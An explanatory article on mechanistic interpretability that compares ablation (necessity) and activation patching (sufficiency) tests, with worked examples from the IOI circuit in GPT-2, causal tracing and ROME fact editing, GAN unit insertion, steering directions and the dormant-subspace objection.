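# Sufficiency and necessity as tests for features and circuits in neural networks

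## Features, circuits and the two causal tests

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. Much of its evidence comes from changing something inside the network while it runs and recording what happens to the output. Researchers can test whether a part is necessary for a behaviour by removing it. If the behaviour disappears, that suggests the part was important. If the behaviour remains, the part may still contribute to it, because another part may do the same job. Biologists have the same difficulty with genes, since an animal may stay healthy without one gene because a second compensates. Interpretability researchers therefore also test whether a part is sufficient, by putting it in or letting it work alone and seeing whether the behaviour appears.

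### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a raw score, its logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. In between, each token position carries a long vector, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and grows by addition. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, write out the rule, which in short form is

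xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where xᵢ is the stream entering layer i, aᵢ is the output of that layer's attention heads, and mᵢ is the output of its MLP block (a small feed-forward network). Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, while the MLP block works on each position separately. No part erases the stream directly. Each one reads the running sum and adds something to it.

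The final stream is therefore the sum of all the parts' outputs. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses this to define a part's direct effect as the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct token. The direct effect excludes the part's influence through later parts. It also treats as fixed the LayerNorm step that rescales the stream before the logits are computed.

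A component is any part of the network on which a researcher can intervene separately, such as an attention head, an MLP block, a single neuron, an edge between two parts, or a sparse feature. The number of components depends heavily on how finely the network is divided. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied models with between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

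A feature is a unit of the network's internal representation, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space, to which researchers assign a role or meaning. A common way of finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a vector c as a short weighted sum

c = e + β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + … + βₖvₖ

in which each v is a feature direction, each β is the strength of that feature on the present input, and e is the error left over. The decomposition shows that a direction is present. It does not show that later layers use it, and Patrawala and colleagues give a reason for caution here. In five of the seven model families they examined, each layer's contribution partly opposed that of the layer just before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, so some of what one layer writes may be gone a layer later. They did not find the pattern in GPT-2.

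A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that researchers propose as the part of the network responsible for a behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used attention heads as the nodes of their circuit, and noted that earlier work by Chris Olah and co-authors had used features instead.

### Clean runs, corrupted runs and ablation

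An intervention must replace the activations it removes, and researchers often take the replacements from a run on a similar input. The clean run is a forward pass on an input that elicits the behaviour, and the corrupted run is a forward pass on a similar input that does not. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Both prompts are in English and concern the location of a landmark, and only the landmark differs. The components found by swapping activations between the two runs always depend on the pair of inputs. This pair will pick out components that deal with the landmark, but it will miss a component that only represents that the answer should be a place, because that component does the same thing in both runs.

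Ablation overwrites a component's activation with a value meant to carry no information about the task. The crudest choice is zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero ablation, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a component's average output as a constant offset, which makes zero an unusual signal. They switched to mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average activation over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation substitutes its activation on some other input, and Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, also try random values drawn to match the component's usual mean and spread.

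None of these ablations is a pure removal. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Ablating the head with resampled values shrank the LayerNorm scaling factor on about 91% of those tokens, compared with 99% for mean values and 100% for zeros. The network divides the residual stream by that factor, so a smaller factor amplifies what is left. Some of a network's apparent resilience to ablation is therefore a side effect of normalisation rather than compensation by other components.

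The usual measure of the damage is the logit difference, the model's raw score for the correct token minus its raw score for a chosen wrong one. It suits the additive structure of the residual stream because each component raises or lowers the difference by a measurable amount, and components that raise both scores equally don't affect it. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it more than other measures but point out that it can also rise because an intervention has lowered the wrong token's score.

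### What necessary and sufficient mean

A component or set of components is necessary for a behaviour if removing it from the otherwise intact network destroys the behaviour. It is sufficient if it produces the behaviour when the rest of the network is corrupted or ablated.

A component can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient, and vice versa. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the two cases as logic gates. In an AND gate, the output appears only if components A and B both work. Removing A ends the behaviour, so A is necessary, but A alone does not produce it, so A is not sufficient. In an OR gate, the output appears if either A or B works. A alone produces the behaviour, so it is sufficient, but it is not necessary, because B still produces the behaviour when A is removed.

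The logic can be put more exactly. Let N be the set of all components, and let f(S) equal 1 if the behaviour occurs when only the components in S are working, and 0 if it does not. Then

S is necessary when f(N∖S) = 0, and S is sufficient when f(S) = 1,

where N∖S is everything outside S. It follows that S fails the test of necessity exactly when everything outside S is sufficient. A removal that does no harm is therefore a finding about the rest of the network. Whether S can produce the behaviour remains open, since f(S) does not appear in the result. In real networks f is a matter of degree, and the identity holds only if the same replacement values stand in for the missing parts in both tests.

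If removing a component harms performance on addition, the component may be necessary for almost everything the model does, not just addition. Li and Subramani ablated the heads and MLP blocks that recurred across examples of a task, using six tasks and five models, and compared the damage with that from ablating random sets of the same size and make-up. On most tasks, ablating the task's own circuit did more damage than ablating a random set. But ablating a different task's circuit reduced accuracy nearly as much as ablating the task's own, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points under one circuit-finding method and 5.4 under another.

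### Indirect object identification

The best-known real case of an OR gate comes from a small grammatical task, indirect object identification (IOI), in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues built their test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 of these sentences, the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the other name by 3.56 on average and was higher 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task and reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model, presumably lower because the correct name is no longer compared with only one wrong name.

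Their circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. Others pass this on and steer attention away from "John". Three name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two measurements besides ablation support this account of the name-movers. The name-movers place an average attention probability of 0.59 on the correct name. And when Wang and colleagues applied each name-mover's output weights to the encoding of a name, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

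When Wang and colleagues removed all three of these heads by mean ablation, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although one would expect the behaviour to collapse without them. Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment with zero ablation on prompts from a single template. Removing the three name-movers reduced the model's margin from 2.57 to 2.29, or by about 11%.

The explanation is self-repair, in which other components change their contributions after an ablation and partly restore the behaviour. Wang and colleagues found eight backup name-movers, heads that contribute little in the intact model and much more once the primary name-movers are ablated. Gong and colleagues measured how much each group contributes towards the correct name. The three primary heads contribute +2.52 in the intact model, and ablating them raises the contribution of the eight backups from +0.57 to +1.68.

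The backups account for only part of the repair. In the same measurements, the other 133 heads move from −0.77 to +0.39, slightly more than the backups do. Some of those 133 normally write against the correct name, and weakening that opposition would raise the margin just as well as new support would. But the backups do contribute. When Gong and colleagues held them at their original outputs after removing the primaries, so that they could not respond, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

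Removing the two groups together exposes the redundancy. The table gives the fall in the margin as Gong and colleagues measured it.

| Heads removed | Sum of the falls when removed one at a time | Fall when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three primary name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backup name-movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The joint loss is 1.9 times the sum of the separate losses, whereas for random sets of the same size the two are roughly equal. But removing all eleven heads leaves about half of the margin, and the model still ranks the right name higher on 71% of prompts. The eleven heads together are therefore not necessary either, if "destroys the behaviour" is read strictly.

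Models also compensate for ablated components on other tasks. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, which switches off random units during training and so encourages redundancy. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that language models trained without dropout also compensate when a whole attention layer is ablated. Rushing and Nanda then found this self-repair after ablating single heads on ordinary text, across several model families. In their illustration, ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, so self-repair accounts for the other 0.3.

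Heimersheim and Nanda are not very concerned about this. They argue that backups usually restore less than the original head supplied, so removing an important head should still have a visible, though smaller, effect. This is a reasonable working rule for a first search, but it gives no way to correct the measurement. Rushing and Nanda found that the amount of repair varies widely from token to token and sometimes exceeds the original effect. The rule also doesn't help much with the name-movers, where the remaining visible effect is a tenth of the margin or less.

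### What this means for definitions

Suppose a researcher defines the circuit for a behaviour as the set of components whose removal seriously damages it. In the IOI task, this definition would exclude three heads that write an amount nearly equal to the whole margin, because removing them reduces the margin of 2.57 by only 0.28. It would also exclude the backups. In a perfect OR gate, applying the definition to A and B one at a time would exclude both, although the behaviour depends on having at least one of them.

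Gong and colleagues prove a stronger version of this point with a toy model. Let q be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are not, let b be the activation of a backup, and let the contribution to the correct answer be

q + (1 − q)b.

In the intact network, q is 1, so the contribution is 1 whatever the value of b. Removing or nudging the backup therefore has no effect, just as with an idle component that doesn't appear in the formula. If the two also have the same activation, no measurement of either one alone in the intact network can distinguish them. Once the primaries are removed, q is 0 and the contribution is b.

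One response is to remove components in groups. This works in the table above, but only because earlier research had identified which heads to group. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and so 2¹⁴⁴ possible groups, which means that finding the right one requires a separate method.

The other remedy is to test what produces the behaviour instead of what destroys it when removed. A researcher can put a component's clean activation into a corrupted run and see whether the right answer returns. This is called denoising, and the reverse, putting corrupted activations into a clean run, is called noising. The researcher can also ablate everything outside a proposed circuit and see whether the circuit performs the task alone. In the OR gate, A and B each pass such a test, even though either could replace the other.

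## Restoring a behaviour by patching one component

Denoising a single component takes three forward passes. The researcher first runs the clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activations. The researcher then runs the corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and records the output, which now favours "Rome" over "Paris". The third pass uses the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces the chosen component's activation with the one stored from the clean run, and later layers compute from the replaced value. If the output favours "Paris" again, the component's clean activation was sufficient to restore the answer in an otherwise corrupted run.

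A search repeats the third pass once for each component. Testing every attention head in GPT-2 small therefore takes 146 passes for each pair of prompts.

### The recovered fraction

A patch usually restores part of the behaviour, so researchers need a scale. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, take the logit difference and set its scale by the two unpatched runs:

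recovered fraction = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 2.0 after the patch. The recovered fraction is then (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. A head that normally reduces the logit difference scores below 0, because inserting its clean activation lowers the difference further.

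The fractions restored by different components don't have to add up to 1, so a score of 0.75 doesn't mean that a component is responsible for three quarters of the behaviour. Two components each score 1 if either can restore the whole answer alone, and each score 0 if patching has an effect only when both are patched.

The same formula works with probabilities, but Zhang and Nanda advise against using them. In one of their experiments on indirect object identification (IOI), the corrupted run gave the correct name a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Using probabilities, they missed one of the two heads known to lower the correct name's logit. They found both when they used the logit difference.

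### Noising and the two logic gates

For noising, the researcher swaps the roles of the two runs and measures how much of the behaviour is lost. On the same scale, the loss is (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted). Suppose noising the component from the example lowers the logit difference from 3.0 to 2.8. The loss is then 0.2 / 4.0 = 0.05, although patching the same component in the other direction recovered 0.75. Both numbers can be correct because the rest of the network ran on the corrupted input in the first experiment and on the clean input in the second.

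Heimersheim and Nanda use their logic gates to work out which components they would find by patching in each direction. Components A and B feed into C, and only C connects to the output.

| Gate | Direction | Patching A | Patching B | Patching C | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | Denoising | No effect, as B is still corrupted | No effect, as A is still corrupted | Restores the output | C |
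| C = A AND B | Noising | Breaks the output | Breaks the output | Breaks the output | A, B, C |
| C = A OR B | Denoising | Restores the output | Restores the output | Restores the output | A, B, C |
| C = A OR B | Noising | No effect, as B is still clean | No effect, as A is still clean | Breaks the output | C |

(In the OR case, they twice write "denoising" where the argument requires "noising".) They expect AND gates where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR gates where heads are redundant. A researcher doesn't know in advance which kind of gate a network contains, which is a good reason to patch in both directions. Sorting all the edges of a circuit into gates requires additional methods, which build on this table.

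Real backup heads are harder to find by denoising than the OR rows suggest. Denoising inserts an activation from the clean run, where a backup head does little because the primary heads are working. Denoising can therefore find primary heads whose importance noising understates and still miss their backups.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists other reasons why a patch may fail to restore a behaviour. The clean activation may be incompatible with the corrupted context around it, or the behaviour may depend on a subspace spread over several activations. So recovering only a small fraction of the behaviour is weak evidence that the patched component does nothing.

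The difference between the two kinds of test also has a simple algebraic form. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) considers a component i with activation αᵢ, whose influence on the output is scaled by a weight βᵢ. What patching achieves depends on

βᵢδᵢ, where δᵢ = αᵢ(donor prompt) − αᵢ(receiving prompt),

while what ablation destroys depends on βᵢαᵢ(receiving prompt). Neither quantity bounds the other without further assumptions. If the component has the same large activation on both prompts, δᵢ is 0 and patching does nothing, although ablation may do great damage. The redundant components of an OR gate are the opposite case, since each has a δᵢ large enough to flip the answer.

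A successful patch does not show whether other components would have worked as well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that researchers often infer "this set is the mechanism" from "changing this set changes the behaviour", which adds the claims that the set is necessary and unique. The experiment supports only the claim that the set is sufficient on average over the prompts. Running noising as well is a step towards showing necessity, but the paper points out that necessity concerns what would have happened on a specific input.

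### Why denoising finds a cross-section

Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented circuit to show what denoising leaves out even when it restores the behaviour. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the second layer responds to the mixture of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". No other part of the network matters for this completion, and the corrupted prompts consist of random English words.

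Noising finds every part of this circuit (the two embeddings, the head and the neuron), but denoising one part at a time finds only the neuron. Restoring the head's output fails because the neuron also needs the embedding of "Peace", which is still corrupted. Restoring the neuron succeeds because its stored activation comes from a run in which the head and both embeddings were clean, so it already includes their effects.

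The same thing happens in any layered network. A component patched from the clean run carries the results of clean computation in every layer before it, so an essential earlier component can remain corrupted without affecting the output. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore say that denoising finds a cross-section of the circuit. The patched activations carry enough clean information to restore the output, but the test does not show which components produced that information.

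Patching the residual stream after the last layer, at the last token, always gives a recovered fraction of 1, because the next-token logits depend on nothing else. Restoring the embeddings of all the changed tokens also gives 1, because it turns the corrupted run back into the clean one. Both scores are guaranteed whatever the network computes, so the informative results come from patching between these two points, where a sweep can show at which layers and positions the network carries the difference between the prompts.

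### Path patching

Component patching sends the new value to everything downstream, while path patching sends it only along chosen routes. In the Nobel example, a researcher could run the corrupted prompt but supply the clean embedding of "Nobel" to the head alone and the clean embedding of "Peace" to the neuron alone. These two paths are enough to restore the behaviour, because the head then computes its clean output and passes it to the neuron. Noising identifies more of the circuit, because a researcher who corrupts the other paths must keep three clean: from "Nobel" to the head, from the head to the neuron, and from "Peace" to the neuron.

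Wang and colleagues introduced the technique to find the IOI circuit. They ran the model on an IOI sentence, but along the direct route from one head to the logits they substituted that head's activation from a sentence with three unrelated names. The route could pass through residual connections and MLP blocks but not through other attention heads, which excluded any influence that depended on a later head. The substitution sharply lowered the logit difference for three heads, the name-movers, and raised it for two others, which showed that their output normally counts against the correct name.

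They then took the name-movers as the new target and patched the routes from earlier heads into the name-movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends. Four heads had the largest effects, and these steer attention away from the repeated name. Each round therefore adds a connection to the circuit as well as a component. Path patching can also separate two arrangements that component patching cannot distinguish. Component A may affect the output only through component B, or it may affect the output directly while B reads from A and adjusts the strength of the signal.

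Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Their worked example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to its input:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x occurs four times, once for each path through the network. Giving each occurrence its own label yields

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

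To test whether the second layer uses the first layer's output, a researcher can set x₃ to a different input and leave the other three unchanged. If the network's output stays the same, the path from f₀ into f₁ doesn't matter on these inputs. Patching the component f₀ can't test this, because it changes x₁ and x₃ together.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score a hypothesis by the average absolute change in output when all the supposedly unimportant paths receive the other input. They divide this by the change when every path receives the other input, then subtract the result from 1 to get the proportion explained. Because the score uses absolute changes, errors in opposite directions on different examples can't cancel.

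Induction is the ability to continue a repeated sequence. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model predicts "athan" because that followed "N" before. On the usual account, a head in one layer marks each token with the token before it, and an induction head in a later layer uses the mark to find what followed the earlier occurrence. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this account in a two-layer attention-only model on 100,000 text excerpts. The paths it requires explained 28.2% of the effect of the two induction heads. Adding paths in which first-layer heads process the same tokens before the induction heads read them raised the figure to 48.6%. The simple account included the right heads, but about half of their effect still depended on other paths, even after this addition.

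### How the corrupted prompt sets the question

Patching detects only the differences between the two prompts, so each corruption tests something different. Heimersheim and Nanda list several corruptions of a clean IOI prompt in which the names appear in the order "John and Mary … John".

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching can trace |
|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is the indirect object, and its position |
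| Alice and Bob … Alice | Where the model represents the names themselves |
| John and Mary … Alice | How the model registers that a name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the components relevant to the task |

When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", denoising single heads identified only one of the three name-movers. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every variant of the method identified all three. The model and task were the same in both experiments, so a researcher who used only the first kind of corruption might have concluded that two important heads were irrelevant.

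For a first search, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt. Small changes make denoising more sensitive, which is usually necessary, but make noising less sensitive. To confirm a circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit supposedly handles. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) still describe noising as the test of necessity and denoising as the test of sufficiency. They warn that the choice of corruption can change which circuit a search recovers.

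### Causal tracing

The experiment that made denoising widely known corrupted the input with random noise instead of using a second prompt. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a method they called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) recalls facts such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. For each of 1,000 facts the model completed correctly, they added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. They then restored activations from the clean run at one token and layer at a time.

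The noise reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one residual-stream vector, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, brought back 8.7 points on average. The ratio of these averages gives a recovered fraction of about 0.47. A strong effect just before the prediction was expected, but the effect at this earlier site in the middle of the network was new.

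To see which parts were responsible, Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring single outputs had almost no effect, so they restored ten adjacent layers at once. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs 1.6. They then restored an early state but kept the later MLP outputs at that token corrupted. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. This form of path patching is better evidence that the MLP blocks are responsible than restoration alone, because it tests whether the restored information has to pass through them.

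Meng and colleagues inferred from these results that MLP blocks in the middle layers store facts about a subject and retrieve them at the last token of its name. To test this idea, they built ROME, a method that inserts a new fact by changing one weight matrix in one of those blocks.

Zhang and Nanda reran the localisation on 145 pairs of factual prompts and compared adding Gaussian noise to the subject with swapping it for another, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. They found the peak in the middle layers with noise, but it barely stood out with swapped subjects. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together.

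Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the network's normal operation as well as removing information, and checked this on 500 IOI prompts. In clean runs, the name-movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After a swap, they attended just as sharply to the other name. After noise, they divided their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean values of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. This recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). The same restoration could therefore make these heads look sufficient or insufficient, depending on what else the corruption had disturbed.

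Restoring several layers together also sharpened the peak. Zhang and Nanda compared the summed effects of patching single MLP layers with the effect of patching the same layers jointly. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the summed peak. An AND gate across layers would produce this result, although restoring a whole window also stops corrupted information from passing between its layers. Either way, the result applies to the whole window rather than to its central layer.

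These findings cast more doubt on a sharp location than on MLP involvement. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapped prompts wherever possible, but they did not conclude that results from noise are illusory, and on some arithmetic problems swapped prompts gave the more concentrated pattern. Heimersheim and Nanda also object that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can recover the answer without any patch.

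### Does tracing show where to edit a fact?

Many readers took ROME's success at editing facts as confirmation that causal tracing had found where models store them. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested that inference fact by fact. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits to that fact should work best in the layers where its tracing effect is large.

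They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For each fact, they calculated the recovered fraction at each layer from probabilities, patching a window of five MLP layers at a time. They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, editing one layer at a time and trying nine layers in total. They measured success as the rise in the false answer's probability divided by the largest rise possible.

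At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to see how much of the variation in edit success each factor accounted for:

| Predictor of edit success | Variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

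This result is partly due to how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other editing goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left more to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

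The relationship was strongest in a task designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible, in which an edit had to make the model give the true answer to a noised prompt. Even there, tracing added only about 3%, and a researcher would still have done better to ignore tracing and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to. Information builds up in the residual stream, so an edit at one layer may override what others contribute. Both experiments test sufficiency. Tracing tests whether restoring a layer's existing clean activation is enough to bring back the old answer, while editing tests whether some change to that layer's weights is enough to produce a new one. Editing succeeded at almost every layer, so successful edits at a traced location can't confirm the trace unless edits elsewhere fail.

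Hase and colleagues used short English prompts and two models of at most 6 billion parameters. Later work on other models has mostly supported their caution. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that editing methods guided by causal tracing tend to disturb similar but unrelated facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives examples in which rewording a prompt changes the layer that tracing identifies. Tracing identified layers 12, 16 and 20 for three wordings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and layers 14 and 18 for two wordings of a fact about the Space Needle. Two facts are too few to show how common this is, but they make it hard to say that a fact is stored in one layer.

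*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a result that looks more favourable to tracing. It examined two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream the correlation was 0.33, because editing still worked in later layers where the tracing effect had faded. These correlations compare averages across layers, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing predicts success for individual facts, so even the high figure doesn't contradict them. Ablation and a gradient-based method located factual recall in Dream in the same layers as tracing did, so tracing wasn't simply malfunctioning there.

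Some researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit. *Moir* (2026), for example, selects the seven consecutive layers with the largest total tracing effect in each model. The study of diffusion models used a more direct method, trying edits at different token positions and layers and measuring which worked.

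## Adding a direction or feature to produce a behaviour

Denoising inserts a component's whole activation, but a feature may take up only a small part of it. To test whether that part is sufficient, a researcher has to insert it alone. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) did this in image generators in *GAN Dissection*. They forced the same units off and then on, and learned different things from the two interventions.

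### Doors in an image generator

The generator of a GAN (generative adversarial network) turns a random vector into a picture through a stack of layers. In the middle layers, each unit produces a coarse map of the picture, with one activation per location. Bau and colleagues first looked for units whose maps matched where an object appeared. In a generator trained on dining rooms, for example, one unit was active over tables of many colours, shapes and materials.

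Such a match is only a correlation, so they also intervened. Let g stand for the layers that follow, and divide the activation into the chosen units at the chosen locations and everything else. Then

picture with the units removed = g(0, everything else)

picture with the units inserted = g(k, everything else)

where k is the units' average activation at places where the object appears. A separate network measured how much of the object each picture contained. The score for a set of units is the average amount after insertion minus the average amount after removal, so a high score can come mostly from either intervention. Bau and colleagues searched for high-scoring sets by gradient descent and kept 20 of a layer's 512 units for each kind of object.

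Removing 20 units for people, curtains or windows erased most of those objects from the generator's pictures of conference rooms. Removing units for tables or chairs only made the furniture smaller or sparser. In bedrooms, windows were as hard to remove as chairs were in conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suspect that the generator has learned which objects are optional in each kind of scene.

"GAN Dissection" tested insertion by setting 20 door units to a fixed high value at one location in generated pictures of churches. The same change produced different doors on different buildings, each with a size, orientation and material that suited the building. Insertion worked best where the picture already had bricks or a window, and it produced no door in the sky or on a tree.

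Removing doors could not have shown this dependence on context, because a researcher can remove a door only where the generator has drawn one, and the generator draws doors only in suitable places. Activating the door units is sufficient to produce a door on a building but not in every location, and the surroundings determine what the door looks like. Bau and colleagues followed the inserted signal through the later layers and found that it had a larger effect near buildings than near trees or sky. The later layers therefore suppress doors that don't fit, but how they do so remained an open question.

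### Features as directions

In language models, researchers usually add directions rather than single units. If h is an activation and v is a vector of length 1 in the feature's direction, the strength of the feature in h is the dot product v·h.

One simple way to find a direction is to subtract average activations. For example, a researcher can average a model's activations on positive film reviews, do the same for negative ones, and take the difference as a sentiment direction. The same method would give a truth direction if applied to true and false statements.

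A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It computes a list of strengths s from the activation, and then a reconstruction ĥ from the strengths:

s = ReLU(W_enc(h − b) + c)

ĥ = W_dec s + b

Here W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of s is called a latent. Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the sum of the latents. The penalty keeps most latents at zero on any one input.

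Each latent has two directions. Its row of W_enc determines which activations switch it on, and its column of W_dec is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Researchers usually name a latent after the text that switches it on, but they add its column of W_dec to the model's activations. The training objective does not reward a latent for affecting the model's output, so adding a latent named "music" may not make the model write about music.

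### Adding a direction

The simplest insertion, known as steering, replaces h with

h + αv

and lets the later layers compute from the result. If adding a sentiment direction makes a model write a glowing review after a neutral prompt, then v at strength α was sufficient for the change on that prompt. The rest of the activation still comes from the neutral prompt, as in a corrupted run.

The conclusion depends on the strength α. Suppose that v·h averages 1 on neutral reviews and 6 on positive ones. Adding 5v then raises a neutral review to an ordinary positive level, while adding 50v puts the model in a state that no review produces. If the text turns positive only when α is 50, the later layers respond to v, but the model's own sentiment signal may be too weak to have that effect. If nothing changes when α is 0.5, the addition may have been too small. Researchers should therefore try a range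 of strengths and compare them with the values of v·h on real text.

Large values of α also damage the text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering and concept detection, accounts for this by having a language model rate each steered response from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. A response that is full of the concept but unreadable might get 2, 2 and 0, which gives an overall score of 0, whereas an ordinary average would give 1.33.

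To choose α, Wu and colleagues draw ten instructions for each concept, find the best strength on half of them and report the score on the other half. They therefore score each direction at its most favourable strength, which may lie far outside the natural range. A high score shows that some strength is sufficient, but the review example requires an ordinary strength to be sufficient.

### Swapping part of an activation

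The second intervention takes the strength from a real input. The researcher runs the model on a base prompt and a source prompt, and replaces the base activation with

h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

where P projects onto the subspace under test. Inside the subspace the activation now has its source value, and outside it nothing changes. If P is the identity, this is ordinary patching of a whole component. If the subspace is a single direction, the formula becomes

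h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v,

which is the same as adding αv with α set by the two prompts. With a neutral base and a positive source from the example above, α would be 5.

A swap is a stricter test than an addition. An addition succeeds if the later layers respond to v in the right way, even if no input ever varies along v. A swap also requires the two prompts to differ along v, since otherwise α is zero. Even a successful swap may not show that the model stores the information in that subspace and later reads it from there.

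Researchers often learn the subspace instead of guessing it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction along which swapping activations produces the output that a hypothesis predicts. Because the search optimises only for that output, it may return any direction that has the right effect, whatever the reason.

### The dormant-pathway objection

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping the value along a direction between two prompts can succeed even when the model does not use that direction. The direction has to combine a "causally disconnected" part, which differs between the prompts but does not affect later layers, with a "dormant" part, which has the same value on both prompts but would affect a later layer if it changed.

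Two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Let activations have the form (x, y), and let the later layers read only y. The source prompt produces (1, 0) and the base prompt produces (−1, 0), so x distinguishes the prompts and y is always 0. Now take the diagonal direction

v = (1, 1)/√2.

The source has strength 1/√2 along v and the base has −1/√2, a difference of √2. The swap therefore adds √2·v, which is (1, 1), and the patched activation is

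(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The value of y is now 1, although it was 0 on both prompts. The difference in x determined the size of the step, and because the step was along the diagonal, part of it changed y.

| Part swapped from source to base | Patched activation | Value that later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| x only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| y only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal v | (0, 1) | 1 |

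Swapping one direction, v, within the activation changes the output, even though swapping the whole activation does not. This suggests that v may not carry the information to the output, because if it did, we would expect swapping the whole activation to change the output too.

Makelov and colleagues expect the problem to be common in MLP blocks. In GPT-2 small, an MLP block's output matrix maps 3,072 hidden units to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation, three quarters of the total, have no effect on the output. Many of these dimensions still carry information from the residual stream. Because the output matrix has full rank, the right change to the hidden units can produce any output. An MLP block between two communicating components therefore probably contains both parts that a misleading direction needs, even if the block contributes nothing to the task.

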